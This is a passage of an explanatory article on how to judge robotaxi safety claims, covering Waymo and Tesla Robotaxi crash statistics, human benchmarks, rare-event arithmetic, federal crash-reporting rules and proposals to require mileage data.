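In an earlier attempt to build a benchmark, cited in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), Goodall estimated that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds the rate of the whole population. Compared with benchmarks lowered by a third to represent such drivers, Waymo has 73% fewer injury crashes by its own method and about 53% fewer police-reportable crashes by the IIHS method. Goodall's ratio covers all kinds of crashes nationwide, so it may not fit these cities or the most serious crashes,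 in which drunk driving probably plays a larger part.

Human taxi and ride-hailing drivers are a closer match for driverless Waymo cars than human drivers in general, because they work in the same places and at the same hours. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used them as a benchmark, with mileage and crashes that Uber had reported to a California regulator. But Scanlon and colleagues point out that the regulator has no standard rule for which crashes to report and doesn't record how severe they were. Companies probably leave out many minor ones. Until better records exist, the crash counts for this benchmark will be much less reliable than those for human drivers in general.

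### Streets, weather and freeways

The location adjustment matches neighborhoods but not individual streets. A square of the map can contain both a fast six-lane road and a quiet side street, and Waymo's software can choose between them. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo may be driving on slower streets than most people do, which would account for part of its advantage. Taking safer routes does make a taxi safer, but the result wouldn't show that the software handles fast roads well.

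Waymo's comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are yearly averages. This probably puts Waymo at a disadvantage. Human drivers crash more often per mile late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night, although crash counts alone can't prove it.

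The comparison is only a weak test of driving in rain, since two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and it doesn't test driving in snow, since none of the five areas gets much. The human benchmark comes from the same places, so the comparison is fair for those cities, but it can't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

The data hub covers only surface streets so far because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. To prepare for a freeway comparison, Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, built separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets from 2023 data in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. On freeways, human drivers' injury crashes ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta. A fleet as safe as Atlanta's drivers would therefore look 3.4 times as dangerous as humans if its owner used the Phoenix benchmark.

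Combining freeway and surface-street miles would usually make a fleet look safer than it is, just as highway miles did for Autopilot. In 2023, the American death rate per mile was 2.7 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Waymo plans to report the two road types separately.

According to the same paper, a good record in minor crashes may not carry over to the worst ones. Fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or an oncoming car. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles to produce one.

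### Relying on Waymo's data

The Waymo and IIHS comparisons both rely on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily. An error in that mileage would distort every rate, but it would have to be very large to change the conclusion. The IIHS result, for example, would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles and reported 50 million. Waymo also files mileage and ride counts with California regulators, so a false total would be consistent with those filings only if they were false too.

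Unreported crashes are a more realistic danger. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA, which later imposed a consent order. Nobody has shown that Waymo did anything similar. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag usually have other witnesses, and often a police report, so it would be difficult to hide hundreds of them. A company could more easily hide two or three, but that would matter only for the serious-injury figure.

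### Harm without a collision

Crash rates cannot measure the problems that driverless cars are said to cause without hitting anything, such as blocking an ambulance. The comparison counts a crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but not one in which two other vehicles collide while avoiding it. The police data also leave out human drivers who cause crashes without being in the collision, but nobody knows whether people and robotaxis cause such crashes equally often.

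Some dangerous behavior also shows up before it has caused many crashes, or any. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter construction zones on freeways, a problem that a low crash rate on surface streets had not revealed. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated every car capable of driverless operation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

### Why the results belong to Waymo

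Waymo's record shows that software can drive in several American cities with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers there, but it would be a mistake to assume that other companies' software can do the same.

Cruise's cars were also Level 4 and drove themselves around San Francisco, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that they crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The types of crashes also differed. Among those IIHS considered police-reportable, 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes were T-bone collisions and 12% happened while a vehicle was reversing, compared with 17% and 2% for Waymo. Cruise did most of its driving in San Francisco, so the streets there may partly explain these differences. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

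Insurers face the same problem when they set prices for a new city. Jang's pricing paper uses a standard actuarial method that blends a city's own record with the average for all cities, giving the city's record more weight when it has more data. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, the method gave each city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46%. For a city with no record, insurers have to rely entirely on data from other cities, where the streets and pedestrians may be different.

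Waymo's totals, like Tesla's, combine many software releases, so they are weaker evidence about the next update than about Waymo's recent cars overall. But the fleet has grown so quickly that roughly a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

The results are even harder to apply to Level 2 driver assistance, because a different company's software would be driving and a human would be supervising it. The crash rates aren't directly comparable either. Airbags in Waymo's cars fired about 0.05 times per million miles on surface streets, while Teslas with FSD (Supervised) had 0.34 major collisions per million miles off highways in 2025. But Tesla's count includes crashes in which only a seat belt pretensioner fired, and its owners drive all over North America, on faster roads and in worse weather. The sevenfold difference therefore doesn't measure how much better Waymo's software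 is, and Waymo's low rate doesn't show what would happen if Tesla's drivers stopped watching the road.

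## How many driverless miles are enough, with Tesla's Robotaxi as the example

By 18 October 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi cars had driven about 3.1 million miles with no monitor aboard, less than Waymo's cars drive in a week. That is enough to learn something about injuries and airbag crashes, but far too few miles to learn anything about deaths, because average American drivers would almost certainly have gone that far without a death too.

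### The arithmetic of rare events

When crashes are rare, chance has a large effect on how many a fleet has. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that happen independently at a steady rate. If a fleet should have λ crashes on average over some distance, the probability that it has exactly *k* is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

For zero crashes, the formula reduces to e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of crashes. A fleet expected to have one crash will have none 37% of the time, and a fleet expected to have three will have none 5% of the time. So if a fleet has had no crashes, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the expected number was no higher than about three, which they call the rule of three.

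A fleet with no crashes can therefore show that it crashes less often than human drivers only after driving the distance over which they would be expected to crash three times. A fleet that has had crashes must drive farther. The last column of the table applies this rule to deaths, using the 2024 US rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles.

| Events the fleet had | Events human drivers would have had | Miles needed if the events are deaths |
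|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.4 billion |

The website Live in the Future applied this test to the 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" that Tesla claimed in July 2026. At the site's benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 1.06 over that distance and have none about 35% of the time. To pass the test, Tesla needed 1.08 million miles without an injury crash. One such crash would raise the requirement to 1.7 million miles, but the earlier miles would still count, so the site is too harsh in saying that a crash "resets the clock".

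A bigger problem with Tesla's July claim is the word "notable". Compton reported the claim from an earnings call, and by then Tesla had filed several driverless crash reports. The test works only if someone defines the event it counts before looking at the record.

The distance needed also depends on how common the event is. The human rates below come from the benchmarks Waymo uses for its five areas, except the death rate, which is national.

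| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 1.6 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

One fleet can therefore have enough miles to measure some types of crash but too few to measure others. In June 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, both statistically significant. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, and would have none 30% of the time.

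A small count can still support a firm conclusion if the expected number is large. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes across all its areas, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

All of these calculations assume that crashes are independent. But a bad software update reaches every car in a fleet at once and could cause a cluster of crashes, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

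### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *F* is the death rate per mile and *n* the number of miles, the chance of no deaths is e^(−*Fn*). Setting that to 5% gives:

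*n* = ln(20) ÷ *F* = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 250 million driverless miles. The rate fell again in 2025, and at 1.1 the requirement would rise back to about 272 million.

Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes much longer than showing that it is no worse than the human rate. Researchers need about 96 deaths to estimate a rate to within 20%, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take 8.8 billion miles. At the 2024 human death rate, it would take 8 billion, which Waymo's fleet would need about 40 years to drive at its mid-2026 pace. It would take even longer if Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human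 drivers.

The national death rate is also a slightly unfair benchmark because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The average fatal crash in the United States involves about one and a half vehicles, so counting vehicles for both Robotaxis and human drivers would lower the requirement from 250 million miles to roughly 170 million.

### Waymo and deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are slightly more than the 250 million needed at the 2024 rate, but 250 million is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. Other drivers started both crashes, but both have to count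 because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault.

At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance, with a 37% chance of two or fewer. Counting vehicles raises the expected number to nearly five and lowers that chance to about 15%. Neither result is good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, or suggests that they are more deadly. If the total stayed at two deaths, Waymo would need about 525 million miles by the stricter count to show that its cars are less deadly. At 3.9 million miles a week, it could reach that distance in a little over a year.

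The evidence from less severe crashes is more encouraging. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for a large share of road deaths, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (87 avoided), 86% fewer that injured cyclists (56 avoided) and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists (36 avoided). A fleet that injures so few pedestrians probably also kills fewer of them than human drivers do, but this is still an inference, because the few remaining crashes could be unusually deadly.

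### Fourteen crashes with monitors aboard

Tesla's Robotaxi got a much worse reputation in its first months. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted the 14 crashes in federal data. The mileage of 800,000 was an estimate by Electrek, a news site about electric cars, not a figure from Tesla. Fortune (2026) repeated Electrek's conclusion that Robotaxi crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers. The headline of EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) added "up to 8x" by another standard.

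There were too many crashes to blame on bad luck. At Tesla's estimate of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, average drivers would have had about 3.5 collisions in 800,000 miles, and the chance of 14 or more would have been about 1 in 50,000. But the Robotaxi count and Tesla's estimate for average drivers measure different things, which a significance test cannot detect.

Tesla's 14 crashes come from reports under the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Companies running automated cars must report damage above $1,000, and lesser damage in some circumstances, such as when no other vehicle was involved. Tesla's benchmark of 229,000 miles leaves out every impact that changes the car's speed by less than 5 mph.

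Until May 2026, only Tesla and NHTSA could see how much this mattered, because Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reprints them. They cover July 2025 to March 2026, and every crash happened with a monitor in the car. Fifteen of the 17 crashes happened by the end of January, one more than the press had counted as of February.

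In seven of the 15 crashes, something else ran into the Tesla: two SUVs from behind, a car reversing in a parking lot, a dog, a pedicab, a motor scooter and a city bus. In the other eight, the Tesla touched something that wasn't moving: a fence, a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck, a construction barricade and, twice, a curb. EVwire gives the average speed of all 17 cars as 5.9 mph.

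Most of these contacts could not have changed the Tesla's speed by 5 mph. It backed into the pole at 1 mph, for example, and three of the others involved only a side mirror. Counting generously, about five might have: the fence at 8 mph, the barricade at 9 mph, the chain at 6 mph, the reversing car, and one of the SUVs, which hit the Tesla hard enough for the monitor to seek a medical evaluation. The expected number is 3.5, and chance alone would produce at least five about 27% of the time, so this count is no evidence of a difference. The benchmark also includes highway driving, which has fewer collisions per mile, so a benchmark for city streets would raise the expected number to nearly five.

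The "eight times" claim fails in much the same way. It uses a human average of one crash per 500,000 miles, which Fortune also quoted. If that average reflects crashes known to the police, it should be compared only with Robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS filtered Waymo's incidents this way and kept 64 of 372. The same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would be 2.4, compared with 1.6 expected from human drivers, and a gap of less than one crash is too small to support a conclusion.

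The press therefore reversed Tesla's counting error by counting Tesla's crashes more broadly than those of human drivers. Correcting the estimate doesn't show that Robotaxi was as safe as a human driver, because safety monitors could still prevent crashes.

### Zero against nine and four

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless operation on 22 October 2026, nine months after it began removing monitors. According to DoNews' Chinese-language summary *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), which is labelled as written by an AI model, the fleet had driven 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Nobody had been hurt, no airbag had deployed, and no car had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

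If those numbers are right, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 1.8% chance, or e^(−4), of having no airbag crashes and a 0.01% chance, or e^(−9), of having no injury crashes. With 95% confidence, the true airbag-crash rate is then at least 25% below the human rate, and the injury-crash rate is at least 67% below.

The airbag result is fragile, because a single airbag crash would have raised the probability of a record that good from 1.8% to 9%. The injury result is much more robust, because Tesla's cars could have had three injury crashes and the count would still have been significantly below nine.

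The mileage seems plausible. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) gives the total as 1 million in early September, and Motorhead puts it at nearly 2 million by the end of that month. To add another 1.1 million by 18 October, the fleet would have to drive about 430,000 miles a week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it drove 558,000 miles in its best week, most of them in Austin. But all of these figures probably come from Tesla, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the mileage.

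DoNews lists cities in Texas, Florida and California, but Motorhead points out that Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California. If the total includes supervised miles from California, the driverless distance is shorter, and the estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have over that distance are too high.

Tesla's benchmark does not look inflated, since it works out to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, slightly below the 3.25 that Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin. But Robotaxi may have done easier driving than the benchmark assumes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in July Robotaxi did not yet use faster routes without someone in the car. For much of the period, the service also closed overnight, when human drivers crash more often per mile. If human drivers would have had three airbag crashes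 instead of four on those roads at those hours, the airbag result would be only borderline. The injury result would hold unless human drivers would have had about three injury crashes instead of nine.

On 2 December, Tesla announced that Robotaxi had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't make clear whether this included supervised driving. To add 6.9 million driverless miles in just over six weeks, the fleet would have had to average almost twice its best week in October. A fast-growing service could do that, but the total is easier to explain if it includes supervised miles. Until Tesla says what the 10 million covers, it isn't a sound denominator for a driverless crash rate.

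### Twenty-four incidents

Tesla's report of no injuries came out around the same time as federal data that look much worse. Motorhead counts 24 driverless Robotaxi incidents from May to September 2026, including one that sent someone to a hospital.

Most of the difference comes from what each count includes. The federal count includes every reportable contact, while Tesla's headline figures include only crashes that involve an injury, an airbag deployment, or someone on foot or on a bicycle. Electrek describes four reports that reached NHTSA between mid-May and mid-June. In Austin, an SUV and a construction truck each backed into a stopped Robotaxi. In Dallas, a Robotaxi drove into a chain across a parking-lot entrance at 5 mph, eight months after another had done the same in Austin. In Houston, a car hit a tree stump at 2 mph. None of the four would count as an injury or airbag crash.

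Motorhead's count also ends earlier than Tesla's, stopping in September after nearly 2 million miles, while Tesla's runs to 18 October. Counts for the same month can differ too, because companies have until the middle of the following month to report less serious crashes. EVwire reported no Robotaxi crashes for June, while Motorhead lists three and Electrek describes one.

The Robotaxi fleet's incident rate fell during September, although later filings could still add to that month's total. The fleet had 18 incidents in roughly its first million driverless miles, which ended in early September, or one per 56,000 miles. It had six in nearly a million more miles over the rest of the month, or about one per 160,000. Motorhead says that crashes surged from three a month to nine in August and six in September, but mileage was growing too.

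It is fairest to compare Tesla's 24 incidents with other reports made under the same order. Waymo reported 372 driverless incidents over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or one per 134,000 miles. Tesla's rate is about one per 80,000. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, and Waymo's count was raised by rules that required companies to report more trivial damage than they must now. Tesla's cars therefore probably bump into things, or get bumped, more often than Waymo's did. However, Waymo's cars were driving in different cities, and the comparison is only weak evidence about serious crashes.

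### The hospital case

Different definitions and dates cannot explain why Tesla reported no injuries if a driverless car was in a crash that sent someone to a hospital before October. Either Tesla left out an injury or Motorhead classified a supervised crash as driverless.

Reports on the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, suggest how such a mistake could happen. NHTSA's November data contain eight Cybercab crashes, but Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, explains that only four were driverless, while in the other four a person was supervising a Cybercab fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. Loynds mentions a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital, but does not make clear whether the car was driverless. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports no injuries in the four driverless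 crashes, all at under 5 mph. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both of the Cybercab's injury crashes happened during tests with a driver.

Tesla's zero may be correct if Motorhead's hospital case is that Austin crash, but it is wrong if the case involved a driverless Model Y. NHTSA's main categories don't distinguish the two, because under the order a car counts as having an automated driving system whether or not a safety operator is aboard. A reader has to check the separate driver-type field, and then the description in case that field is wrong.

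"Hospitalization" also covers very minor harm in these filings. Tesla used it for the monitor who reported pain after the SUV hit the car from behind in July 2025.

The dispute matters more for Tesla's credibility than for the statistics. If Tesla had one injury crash instead of none, with nine expected at the benchmark rate, the probability of a record that good by chance would rise from 0.01% to 0.12%. That would still be strong evidence that Tesla's injury rate is below the benchmark. But an omitted injury would be a reason to doubt the other counts Tesla reported as zero, including airbag deployments, where one missing crash would overturn the result.

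### When a remote operator drives

The collision with the Houston tree stump was one of the five Robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The car had stopped on a dead-end street, and the operator, trying to get it out, drove it up a grassy slope and into the stump. According to Electrek, this was the first report in which Tesla listed a remote driver as the operator type. For the two earlier crashes, into the fence and the barricade, Tesla mentioned that a remote operator was driving only in the descriptions.

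Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds repeats the point. This would be true of any set of crash reports, because an intervention that avoids a crash doesn't produce one. To learn whether remote driving is dangerous, researchers would need to know how many times operators took over, since five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000. Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers.

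Waymo has tried to avoid the problem. It told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter, quoted by Electrek, that it had never used remote driving. Its staff give the car advice that the software can reject. Specially trained staff can also prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

Whether to count these crashes depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to allow the service in a city should include them, because getting stuck and needing rescue is part of how the service works. Someone studying only the software could exclude them, but would then have to count how often the cars got stuck. Otherwise the software's failures would be missing from its record, as they are under supervision.

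Remote staff could also prevent crashes, as a supervisor in the car does. They probably prevent few, because the car had usually stopped before they took over, and cellular delay would make it hard for them to react to a sudden hazard. Driverless miles with remote support are therefore a much better measure of the software than supervised miles.

### What supervised miles could not show

Driverless miles are much more informative than supervised miles. In the earlier worked example, even ten billion supervised miles were not enough to distinguish between three very different driverless crash rates. The table shows how many major collisions to expect at each rate over Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles.

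| Share of errors humans catch | Driverless collisions per million miles | Expected in 3.1 million miles | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.72 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 99% | 6.12 | 19 | 1 in 170 million |

If Tesla's report is correct, the bottom row is effectively impossible for Robotaxi. Even if Tesla had missed or left out five such crashes, five would still be far too few to fit the 19 expected in that row.

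The result doesn't apply directly to the software in customers' cars. Robotaxi runs a modified version, on roads and at hours that Tesla chooses, while the example uses figures from owners driving across the country. On a rural highway at night, a customer's car could still belong in the bottom row. The crash measures also differ, because Tesla's report counts airbag crashes, a narrower category than the major collisions in the example.

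Within Robotaxi's own service area, though, the evidence accumulates quickly. Ruling out the middle row with 95% confidence would take 4.2 million driverless miles without a major collision, 1.1 million more than Tesla had in mid-October. At that month's best weekly pace, the fleet could drive the remaining miles in two weeks.

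## The data a fair claim needs and who would have to publish them

Tesla's report of 3.1 million driverless miles is hard to interpret without knowing which roads the cars drove on, at what hours, and whether a human was supervising for any of those miles. Other companies' figures have similar gaps. A fairly small set of data would fill them, and the companies already hold most of it.

### The minimum dataset

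| Data | Why a fair claim needs it |
|---|---|
| Who was driving, and who could intervene | Supervisors prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so supervised and driverless records have to stay separate. |
| Miles in each mode of operation | Crash reports can double because the software got worse or because the fleet drove twice as far. |
| Road class, place and time of day, for miles as well as crashes | Human crash rates vary so much with all three that an easy route can look like good software. |
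| Every crash above a stated severity, whoever caused it | Counting airbag crashes on one side and tow-away crashes on the other can create most of an apparent advantage. |
| Software version | People will ride with the current version, and an older one may have earned the good record. |
| Remote driving, including takeovers that ended well | Five crashes with a remote operator driving mean little without the number of times operators drove. |
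| Whether the car was carrying anyone | An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. |
| A human benchmark with the same breakdown | Researchers can adjust for road type or time of day only if they know it for both groups. |

The row on place matters even within one city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a driverless fleet in San Francisco that began testing in areas where people crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove where the human crash rate was more than 30% above that average. Using the county average throughout would have favored the fleet at first and penalized it later.

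A company could publish all of this as totals, without revealing anyone's trips. Monthly figures for five cities, two classes of road, four parts of the day and two modes of operation would come to 960 rows a year. Most rows would contain no serious crashes, but researchers could combine rows to suit their question.

Software versions are harder to account for, because a company may replace one before it has driven enough miles to measure its crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues suggest reporting several periods side by side, such as the life of one version, a rolling window of recent miles, and the fleet's whole history. A company should choose the periods before it looks at the results, so that it can't start one just after a month with many crashes.

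The human benchmark has to come from government because police forces record the crashes and highway agencies estimate the miles, and the companies can't supply either. National crash data can appear more than a year after the period they cover, while robotaxi reports take only a few months, so comparisons often use robotaxi data from this year and human data from last year. Government would also have to publish better mileage estimates, broken down by hour and street.

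If a company wants to use supervised miles to estimate driverless safety, it also needs to publish the record of interventions described earlier.

### The RAVE checklist

Even with complete data, a researcher can choose a comparison that favors one side. The *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) is an attempt to prevent this. Scanlon and colleagues wrote it after a two-day meeting of specialists in Washington in January 2024. Its 15 recommendations cover how to make a comparison, what to disclose, and what to conclude.

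Some items on the checklist are required. A study must account for differences in how people and companies report crashes, and for the main sources of uncertainty. It must give the dates and sources of its data, and state where the cars drove and whether a human operator or supervisor was present. It must also use the same units for both crash rates it compares, since the national rate of crashed vehicles per mile is 1.8 times the rate of crashes per mile.

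Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of Tesla's preferred measure, miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1,000,000 miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both go 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

When it is unclear which method is most accurate, the checklist recommends the one that makes the automated system look less safe. Seven of the 15 authors worked for companies developing driverless vehicles, so this advice runs against their employers' interests. It is a good rule for any claim a company advertises. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs the best estimate as well, because people also die when a safer system is delayed.

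In their checklist, Scanlon and colleagues call for narrow questions. "Is this system safer than human drivers?" is too broad because it doesn't specify a type of crash, a place or a group of drivers. A better question is whether one company's driverless cars have fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same area. Scanlon and colleagues also consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions about driverless operation from the record of a supervised system, because a supervisor can take over.

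The checklist is weakest on exposure. Adjusting for differences in roads and conditions is only "recommended", and even required items apply only where the data allow. A study could therefore comply without correcting for a large difference in road types, as long as it disclosed the problem. The checklist was written for Level 4 fleets, which mostly work in a few cities. For driver assistance, which people use heavily on highways, the adjustment should be compulsory.

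More data can also make cherry-picking easier. A company with data from hundreds of millions of miles can examine hundreds of combinations of city, crash type and period, then publicize the most favorable results. In their later paper, Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing the benchmark and the crash definitions while the mileage is still low, as Waymo has done for freeways. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a standard for such studies, partly because of the checklist.

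### What American companies have to report

The Standing General Order (SGO) provides much of the crash data in the table but none of the mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports like these as a way to spot safety problems and considers studies that account for exposure stronger evidence for comparisons. It also warns that mileage alone doesn't make a comparison valid, because the benchmark and conditions have to match too.

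Without mileage, IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or the smaller companies, whose cars had 70 of the 159 crashes it counted. Only Waymo was volunteering its driverless mileage when the study came out in July 2026.

Waymo has offered its data for download since late 2024. The files give the mileage for each square of the map and add details to each federal crash report, including the police's injury rating and whether an airbag deployed in any vehicle. They do not provide the full table, because Waymo's totals combine many software versions.

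Tesla's October 2026 report gave a driverless total, so outsiders can now calculate a rough crash rate for the whole Robotaxi fleet. They still need a breakdown by city, road and time of day to compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

An amendment to the SGO loosened the reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and only one company needs to report each crash, unless another has different information. Companies no longer have to report damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle runs into their automated car and the crash isn't otherwise serious. Any fall in robotaxi crash reports after that date could therefore come from the new rules.

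The SGO also sets different reporting thresholds for the two kinds of system. According to NHTSA's text, a company must report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag fires, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated cars, companies must also report crashes in which any vehicle needs towing, and many that only damage property.

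Tesla doesn't have to report a crash in which a car using FSD (Supervised) hits another car and needs a tow truck, if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to a hospital. It would have to report the same crash if the car were a Robotaxi. Researchers therefore can't use the federal reports to count tow-away crashes with FSD, which they would need to do for a comparison with Tesla's own national average.

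### Redacted reports

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written description. In a letter that Senator Markey's office published in June 2026, he and Senator Blumenthal complain that only Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes, and ask why NHTSA lets it redact "all details".

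That wording is too strong, because injury severity, airbag deployment and several other fields remain public. But the confidential version field can show which software was running, and the confidential description field may be the only sign that a remote operator was driving, as it was in two Robotaxi crashes.

NHTSA could fix much of this without a new law. The SGO already instructs companies to limit confidentiality requests to specific information and to bracket it in the crash description. The agency can reject a request, and it says it will keep reviewing whether it can release more. A company may have a legitimate reason to keep details of its software secret, but that reason doesn't extend to the basic facts of a crash, such as that a car backed into a pole at 1 mph.

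### Should companies have to report mileage?

NHTSA refused to require mileage in SGO reports, saying in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published on 26 May, that this would change the program's focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency called the SGO "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it had not designed the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still demand mileage during an investigation.

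Three weeks later, the two senators wrote that NHTSA had described the problem without solving it. They want companies to report miles, fleet size, road type, operating conditions and non-crash incidents, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. They also want companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim. Their letter asked NHTSA for answers by 6 July. The rules had not changed by 23 July, when IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system wasn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

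Mileage data would help NHTSA find defects as well as compare companies, although the agency is right that it can notice an alarming crash without them. If monthly crash reports about a system rise from 50 to 100 while its mileage triples, crash reports per mile have fallen by a third. If the mileage hasn't changed, reports per mile have doubled, and the agency should find out why.

Reporting mileage needn't add much paperwork. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on the SGO, down from 31,319 before the amendment. It expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated cars. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage report, the total would rise by about 1,600 hours, or 8%. Setting up the system would take additional time, but a robotaxi company already tracks where its cars go.

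Carmakers already object to the burden of crash reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the industry, told NHTSA that the official estimate of this burden was too low because manufacturers have to review every crash they hear about, not only those they report. Manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate reporting rule. The burden will grow as driver assistance spreads, since about half of 2025 model-year cars were available with a hands-on Level 2 system.

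This is a reasonable complaint about reviewing crashes, but it hardly applies to mileage. A stronger objection for Level 2 systems is that some carmakers may not know how far their customers drive with the software on. NHTSA could start with robotaxi fleets and any carmaker that advertises a crash rate, since that carmaker must already have counted the miles.

The Alliance wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 crash reports. That would remove the national record of crashes involving FSD (Supervised) and leave outsiders more dependent on Tesla's own figures. The Alliance also wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, citing a UN regulation that uses five. NHTSA rejected both ideas. It said the longer window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on.

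The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also complains that the SGO data are of limited use because nobody has adjusted them for miles traveled. That is a good reason to collect mileage. The group says it could support a national data repository if states could not require separate reports. California's regulators already collect mileage from Waymo, so if the federal government stopped states from doing this without collecting mileage nationally, researchers would have less data than they do now.

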